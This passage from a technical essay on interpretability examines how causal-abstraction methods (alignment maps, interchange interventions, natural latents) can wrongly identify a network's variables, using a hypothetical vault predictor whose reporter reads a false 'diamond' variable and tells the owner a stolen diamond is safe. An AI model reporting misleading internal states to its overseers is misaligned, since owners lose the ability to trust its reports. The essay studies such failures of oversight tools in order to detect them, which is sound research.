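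Then a thief takes the diamond out through a ventilation shaft and doctors the picture. The predictor sets D to 0, but the candidate still has the value for "present" because nobody has used the door. A reporter that reads the candidate will therefore give the owner the wrong answer, that the diamond is safe. Counterfactual simulation does not reveal the error either, because copying the candidate's value from this run into untampered runs leaves the diamond in their pictures, which matches the new run's forecast.

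The appearance variable P could pass the tests only because they included too few runs with tampering. More such runs would not rule out the door variable unless people also varied how the thief gets in. A variable's causal role consists of what sets it and what it affects. Swap tests check the effects by intervening, but they check the causes only by comparing the candidate with human labels. A parasite feature can match the causes with one part of the network and the effects with another.

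### Which safeguards help

Restricting the map prevents the most extreme false matches. Rotations, which are linear, did not find the false carry variable in Llama, and they matched the name-order algorithm in the Pythia models only after training. But a linear map can also miss variables the network does use, since some networks store information non-linearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* therefore recommends choosing the type of map case by case, and favours linear maps only where there is reason to expect linear encoding.

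Researchers can also report the score for maps of increasing complexity. In the largest Pythia model, the complexity needed for a perfect score fell during training, which a single score from the most powerful map would not have shown. It is still unclear how simple a map must be before its success counts as evidence. Researchers never settled the same question when it arose years ago about probes, which can also learn a task instead of revealing what a network represents.

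Testing on new inputs shows which maps have memorised their training examples. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training set. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, even the complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear one did fairly well.

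A parasite feature can also pass this test. In another experiment from *Parasite Features*, a map made the topic of a review control whether Llama judged it positive or negative. Copying the topic from "The concert was impressive and rewarding" into a sentence about a breakfast pushed the model towards a chosen label, regardless of the adjectives. With nouns and adjectives not used to train the map, swaps between topics still made the target label about 37 times more probable relative to the other label. The map had found general directions for topic and sentiment, which also work for new words. In the vault example, holding out whole methods of theft would be more useful than holding out individual runs. Training the map without any thefts through the ventilation shaft, then testing it on them, would expose the door variable.

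Running the same search on an untrained network gives a baseline. If the score is high there too, a high score on the trained network is not evidence of anything it learned. A low baseline doesn't rule out parasite features, because they may depend on directions that only training creates. It also helps to use the same kind of map to test a hypothesis about the trained network that is almost certainly false, such as that it carries a seven. For the predictor, a researcher could try to make the diamond's presence control the colour of the vault's walls. If that works, the map is too flexible for its success with the diamond to mean much.

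Ablation tests whether the network needs the candidate, which swap tests do not. It also suits the vault, because forecasts can be checked against the actual video without anyone having to judge where the diamond is. Removing what the map reads from the door variable should make some of the forecast shadows wrong but leave the forecasts of open thefts intact. The researcher has to remove only the direction the map reads, because removing the direction it writes to would also damage D. A small effect doesn't prove that a candidate is false, since a network with a second copy of the diamond variable could also be unharmed by the ablation.

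Another check compares the edited activations with those the network produces by itself. *Parasite Features* discusses work by Grant and colleagues (2025), who distinguish harmless departures from normal activations, which do not affect later layers, from harmful ones that switch on hidden pathways. This check would catch the two-neuron illusion because the second neuron takes a value it never has in ordinary runs. It is weaker against parasite features because their steering directions are active in normal use. After the edit, a sentence about one man might have activations much like those for a sentence about several men. Similarly, editing the door variable would leave the predictor in a state like the one an ordinary theft produces, apart from the record of the door.

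The definition of causal abstraction suggests a stricter test. The theorem about unrestricted maps applies only when interventions use values from other runs, but a full constructive abstraction must also hold for every other value that counts as "diamond present". No one can try them all, but setting the candidate to many of them, as in the carry experiment, tests more than swaps do. A theory of how networks encode information would also help by giving a reason to allow some maps and exclude others, but the evidence so far suggests that networks encode some variables linearly and others non-linearly.

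Researchers can use knowledge of the particular network in place of a general theory. Makelov and colleagues found one direction for the position of a name that they consider genuine. Earlier work had traced which parts of the model pass this information along, so they searched in the main channel between those parts, where they think illusions are less likely. They then checked the direction's role with experiments that measured more than its effect on the final answer. For the vault, this would mean tracing a candidate variable back to the footage that sets it and forward to the picture it changes. The door variable would fail this test because the predictor itself has no pathway from the door to the diamond.

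## Several exact matches, and what could single one out

Even if every remaining alignment map is linear and follows pathways that the network really uses, more than one set of variables can match the network exactly.

### Two sets of variables for one system

Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, gives the example of two particles on a line, at positions x₁ and x₂. Each particle stays where it is unless someone moves it, and neither affects the other. Spirtes then describes the same particles with two different variables:

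y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂.

y₁ and y₂ determine the positions, since x₁ = (2y₁ − y₂)/3 and x₂ = (2y₂ − y₁)/3. Like the positions, the new variables keep their values until someone interferes, so both causal models have the same form, with two variables that each depend only on their own past.

The models disagree about what it means to change one thing. Suppose the particles start at 2 and 3:

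| Change | x₁, x₂ | y₁, y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3 | 7, 8 |
| Set x₁ to 0 and leave x₂ alone | 0, 3 | 3, 6 |
| Set y₁ to 4 and leave y₂ alone | 0, 4 | 4, 8 |

Moving one particle changes both of the new variables, and changing one of the new variables moves both particles.

The same can happen in a neural network. If a network adds two numbers, its output is x₁ + x₂ in one description and (y₁ + y₂)/3 in the other, and both descriptions pass every interchange intervention. Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows only rotations, so it would not find this recoding. But (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 are a rotation of the original numbers, and they pass too.

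What it means to change a variable also depends on which other variables we hold fixed. Lowering y₁ from 7 to 4 puts the particles at 0 and 4 if y₂ stays the same, but at 0.5 and 3 if x₂ stays the same. Spirtes has a similar example with variables that are 0 or 1, which we can adapt to the vault. Let M be 1 if the picture matches what is really on the pedestal. In a hidden theft, M is 0. Changing it to 1 makes the picture show an empty pedestal if we hold the diamond variable D fixed, but brings the diamond back if we hold the appearance variable P fixed.

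*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends the result to linear structural equation models in general, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Until that date, all the evidence that emeralds are green is equally good evidence that they are grue.

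### Simplicity and ease of intervention

Sometimes one set of variables gives a simpler model than another. In another of Spirtes' examples, A causes B through the equation B = 3A + noise. If we describe this system with 2A + B and A + 2B instead, each new variable depends on the other once the system has settled. The model now has a causal loop and correlated noise, so the original variables are simpler. But the equations for the two descriptions of the particles have the same form, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

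We could also prefer variables that vary independently. If the two positions are independent and equally variable, y₁ and y₂ have a correlation of 0.8, which counts against them. But Spirtes points out that linear systems with normally distributed variables have infinitely many sets of independent variables. For example, rotating two independent positions with the same normal distribution gives another independent pair. Other distributions can be more informative, and Casini, Moneta and Capasso, in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, use independent components of the data to detect badly defined variables. This might not help in the vault, because theft and tampering are correlated. Thieves tamper with cameras to steal, so mixtures of the two variables could look more independent than the real ones.

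Ease of intervention seems to favour the particles' positions. Someone can push one particle without touching the other, whereas changing y₁ alone requires coordinated movements in two places at once. Spirtes doubts that this argument generalises, because many variables do not have separate locations. Inflation and national income describe the same economy, and a drug might change total cholesterol without changing the difference between its two kinds. In a neural network, a researcher can change any combination of activations about as easily as a single one, so ease of intervention does not favour any particular set of variables.

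Philosophers who define causes through interventions have also suggested choosing variables whose relationships hold in many circumstances and can be modeled with few arrows. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that James Woodward's influential interventionist account does not constrain the choice of variables effectively, so it either fails to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or recommends explanations that are too abstract.

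### Counting the explanations of small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they searched it in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They removed neurons and connections to find every smaller network, or circuit, that still computes the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each remaining neuron as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or".
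- **Algorithm first.** They started with a logical formula and looked for groups of neurons that hold its intermediate values, keeping only matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The algorithm-first search tested only two formulas but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

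The larger number exaggerates the problem for causal abstraction, because the circuit-first search did not use interventions to test its interpretations. A circuit from another of their networks shows how interventions could narrow the list. Its last hidden layer has two neurons, u and v, and two of the listed interpretations differ only in how the output depends on them. In one, the output is "not u", and in the other it is "v and not u". On the input (1, 0), u is 0 and v is 1, and on (1, 1), u is 1 and v is 0. In ordinary runs v is always 1 when u is 0, so the two interpretations always agree. But if we copy u from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (1, 1), both neurons are 0. The output should then be 1 under "not u" and 0 under "v and not u", so this single swap would rule out at least one of them.

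The 159 matches are better evidence of non-uniqueness because they all passed the swap tests. Still, two binary inputs give only 16 ordered pairs of base and source, so a perfect score is easier to get than on a richer task.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other logical operations and different network sizes. These are the median numbers of explanations, leaving out networks in which the search found none:

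| Neurons in each hidden layer | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first match. Training a network on several operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations. This is mildly encouraging for narrowing down explanations of large models, which have to use the same neurons for many purposes. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

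Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues see no good reason to reject a very different explanation just because it needs one more neuron. They suggest that a fuller version of causal abstraction might be strict enough, since it would require accounting for all the network's states and justifying any omission.

They also consider the view that an explanation needn't be unique if it helps people predict and control a network. Wu and colleagues defended DAS partly on these grounds. Classical mechanics is a precedent, because its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. The vault's owner could accept this view for explanations that give the same answer about hidden thefts. D and P give different answers, so the owner has to know which one a reporter is reading.

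### A diamond and its copy

Suppose a thief can replace the diamond with a copy that looks the same and weighs the same. Let F be 1 if there is a copy on the pedestal, and let K be 1 if the pedestal holds anything that looks and weighs like a diamond. With T for camera tampering and U for tampering with the scale, the equations for the diamond's appearance and the scale's reading are now

K = max(D, F), P = max(K, T) and W = max(K, U).

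If no run contains a copy, D and K are always equal, and changing D alone affects the video and the scale in the same way as changing K alone. The scale distinguished the diamond from its appearance, but it can't distinguish it from something that also has the right weight. Under Lewis's account of definition by causal role, "diamond" would then have two equally good candidates and would name neither.

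A staged run with a copy can separate them. We take the candidate's value from that run and insert it into an open theft, where the pedestal is empty. The forecast should change to show a diamond on the pedestal if the candidate is K, and should still show an empty pedestal if it is D.

This works only if the predictor distinguishes diamonds from copies. Apart from tampering, the video and the scale depend only on K, so a predictor that forecasts only these two may never compute D. A search would then find K, label it "diamond", and give it a perfect score on every run without a copy.

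The owner could add a sensor that measures how well the stone conducts heat, which diamonds do unusually well. That would expose many copies, but K would still have a counterpart, "anything that looks, weighs and conducts heat like a diamond". Adding more sensors would rule out more copies, but not this kind of variable.

The owner's purpose gives a reason to prefer D. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) argues that whether an intervention is well defined depends on the effect we want to study. The effect must be definite, and the intervention must be suitable for measuring it. Putting "something that looks and weighs like a diamond" on the pedestal has a definite effect on the video and the scale, but not on the owner's wealth, because a real diamond is worth much more than a copy. Dong concludes that we should choose variables for a particular study instead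 of looking for ones that suit every purpose. By this reasoning, the owner should look for D, but a predictor that doesn't forecast the owner's wealth may contain only K.

### Reinterpreting the predictor

Logic has a more general version of the problem. An interpretation of a language assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate, such as "is on the pedestal", which makes every sentence true or false. We can think of training a reporter as searching for an interpretation of the predictor's activations that makes the human's answers true, and there are usually many.

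Some of the unintended matches are harmless. Suppose the vault also contains a lamp, and we interpret "the diamond" as the lamp and "the lamp" as the diamond. We also reinterpret "is on the pedestal" so that it applies to the lamp whenever the diamond is there, and to the diamond whenever the lamp is there. "The diamond is on the pedestal" is then true in exactly the same runs as before. If we adjust all the other predicates in the same way, no question can reveal the change, but the owner still gets the right answers.

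Other interpretations match the human's answers so far but differ on new questions. For example, "the diamond is in the vault" might mean that nobody has come through the door.

An interpretation is easy to find if nothing else restricts the choice. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of objects and their properties, is true under some interpretation. The natural numbers provide enough objects to build one. A reporter could therefore make any consistent set of human answers "true" of a predictor, even if the answers were wrong. The theorem on unrestricted alignment maps gives a similar result even when the match must also survive swaps.

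Requiring the right causal role rules out many interpretations, but not those with the same structure. A diagram of small balls circling a large one could represent the solar system or an early model of the atom, and nothing in the diagram shows which. For the predictor, human labels supply the missing connection to the world, but they are unreliable in the cases that matter most. Researchers have proposed other ways to narrow the choice.

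### Variables that different models must share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one model's variables must also be present in another. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. A latent Λ (lambda) is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, the two observations are independent. In symbols, Pr(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = Pr(X₁ | Λ) × Pr(X₂ | Λ).
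- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature is approximately natural for two separate portions of gas in the same container. We can work out the temperature from either portion, and once we know it, learning the details of one portion gives us almost no information about the details of the other.

If one agent's latent Λ is natural, it must be a function of the other agent's latent, provided that the other latent satisfies mediation. Mediation requires all the information shared by the two observations to pass through the other agent's latent. Redundancy means that Λ is part of this shared information, so the other agent's latent must contain it.

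No weaker condition would guarantee a translation. The other agent could use either X₁ or X₂ as its latent, because X₁ cannot vary with X₂ once X₁ is known, and the same holds with the two swapped. A latent that can always be translated must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

Two natural latents for the same observations must determine each other, so they are the same variable apart from relabelling. Causal role alone did not provide this kind of uniqueness. But many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the observations always agree on some quantity and are otherwise independent.

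Approximate versions are more common, and the theorem covers them too. It measures uncertainty in bits, with one bit being the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The second batch usually gives the same result, so it leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first. By the theorem, any variable that explains the connection between the batches, such as the coin's bias, must determine the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

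We can apply this to the vault by taking the video and the scale as the two observations. Suppose that theft, camera tampering and scale tampering each happen independently in one case out of ten, and that there are no copies. Mediation holds exactly for D, because the two kinds of tampering are independent. Redundancy holds approximately, because either the video or the scale alone reduces the uncertainty about D from 0.47 bits to 0.08. The theorem guarantees that any other latent that explains how the video and the scale are connected determines D to within 0.16 bits.

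This guarantee is too weak for the owner, because a predictor that contained the appearance variable P and no separate variable for the diamond would satisfy it. P is identical to the video, so it satisfies mediation automatically, and it determines D to within 0.08 bits. All remaining uncertainty comes from hidden thefts, in which P shows a diamond that isn't there.

Copies cause a different problem. If nobody tampers with the sensors but copies are possible, the video and the scale each reveal K exactly, but neither reveals D for certain. K is then an exact natural latent, so this criterion selects K rather than the real diamond.

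Choosing different observations can help. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the results of detailed laboratory tests on two halves of the stone. Either result alone would show whether the stone is a diamond, and the halves might otherwise vary almost independently. "This is a diamond" would then be close to a natural latent, whereas "this looks and weighs like a diamond" would not explain why both halves have the crystal structure of diamond. But the guarantee applies only if the predictor makes the right predictions about such tests, and a predictor trained on footage might not make any predictions about them.

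The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. The function from the predictor's latents to the human's could be very complicated, and the researcher would still have to find it. The theorem does not prove that many different systems will tend to represent natural latents where they exist, but Wentworth and Lorell expect this, partly because limited capacity favors passing on only the information that a system's observations share.

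### Which interventions identify which variables

Other researchers have studied what data would be enough to recover hidden variables. In *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025) consider pairs of observations made before and after a random, unknown intervention. Brehmer and colleagues had shown in 2022 that such pairs are enough to identify the hidden causal model if interventions can affect each hidden variable separately. Li and colleagues allow interventions that affect several variables at once. They show how to calculate how much of the model a given set of interventions can identify, which may be only a coarser version of it.

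For example, suppose the diamond sits in a small case, and every thief takes both. Pairs of recordings might then identify a variable for "the diamond and its case" without separating the two. Recordings in which someone removes only the diamond could separate them. An owner could use the result to find out in advance which thefts to stage for the level of detail they need.

However, this approach needs interventions that leave some trace in the observations. If a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect copy, the recordings before and after are identical. Finding the variables that produced some footage is also different from finding the variables that a particular predictor uses. *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, argues that the same kind of theory can specify which variables researchers can recover from a network's activations, and under what assumptions. It also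 warns that, without controlled supervision, researchers mostly can't verify claims about what a model would have done under an intervention nobody observed. Staged runs would provide some of that supervision for the vault, but only for the kinds of theft that people can stage.

The hidden factors in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* come from the low-level system's causal graph. Each factor collects influences from some low-level variables and passes them on to others. To make the factors unique, the paper adds an "anchor assumption", which requires roughly that each factor have some low-level variables that affect it and no other factor, and some that it alone affects.

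A tiny version of the vault shows why anchors matter. Suppose one neuron, d, tracks the diamond and affects the forecasts of both the video and the scale. Another neuron, u, tracks tampering with the scale and affects only the scale forecast. At least two different pairs of factors describe these connections:

| Description | One factor | Other factor |
|---|---|---|
| Separate appearances | "Looks like a diamond": from d to the video | "Weighs like a diamond": from d and u to the scale |
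| A common cause | "Diamond": from d to the video and the scale | "Scale tampering": from u to the scale |

Neither description satisfies the anchor assumption. In the first, d is the only neuron that affects the "looks like a diamond" factor, but d also affects the other factor. In the second, the "scale tampering" factor affects only the scale forecast, which the "diamond" factor also affects.

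If we add a third neuron, t, that tracks camera tampering and affects only the video forecast, there is only one possible description with two factors, because every factor now has its anchors. One factor goes from d and t to the video, and the other goes from d and u to the scale. These factors are the diamond's appearance and its apparent weight, and the diamond has no factor of its own. It would get one if the network computed d from earlier neurons, because a factor would then have to connect those neurons to d. Whether a description is unique in this sense depends on how the network organises its computation, and the unique description may not include the concept the owner wants.

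### Where a variable came from

A variable's origin could provide evidence that its present causes and effects do not. Many philosophers of language think that what a name refers to depends partly on its history. Astronomers gave Neptune its name in 1846, and people today can refer to the planet, even if they know very little about it, because they learned the name through a chain of speakers that goes back to those astronomers.

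A researcher could similarly trace a candidate variable back through the predictor's training. They would introduce different kinds of footage in a known order, such as ordinary days, then open thefts, then camera tampering, then copies of the diamond, and save the network at many stages. At each stage, they would search for new variables and track the ones already found. Understanding the network while it is simple and following it as it grows might also be easier than starting with the finished predictor.

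This could expose some false matches. The two parts of the earlier candidate, which reads from the door variable and writes to the diamond variable, might have developed at different times. If the predictor was already tracking the door to forecast shadows before it was trained on any thefts, that part of the candidate did not develop to represent a stolen diamond.

The method requires a lot of control over training, and changing the order of the footage might change what the network learns. The researcher also has to recognise the same variable in successive versions, even though training could move it to different activations or give it a new use. If the network changes too much between two saved versions, the researcher can't trace the variable from one to the next.

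Even a complete history may not identify which variable follows the diamond. Before the predictor has seen any tampering, one variable can serve as both D and P. Once the predictor sees tampered footage, it may develop that variable into two, one that follows the diamond and one that follows the picture. Because both came from the same variable, their history narrows the search to these two but does not show which one follows the diamond.

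The word "jade" has a similar history. Europeans used it for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, until chemists distinguished them in the nineteenth century. Tracing the word back to earlier speakers would not reveal which mineral they meant, because they used it for both. Likewise, if the footage that first produced the predictor's "diamond" variable included unnoticed copies, the variable's history would connect it to both the copies and the diamonds.
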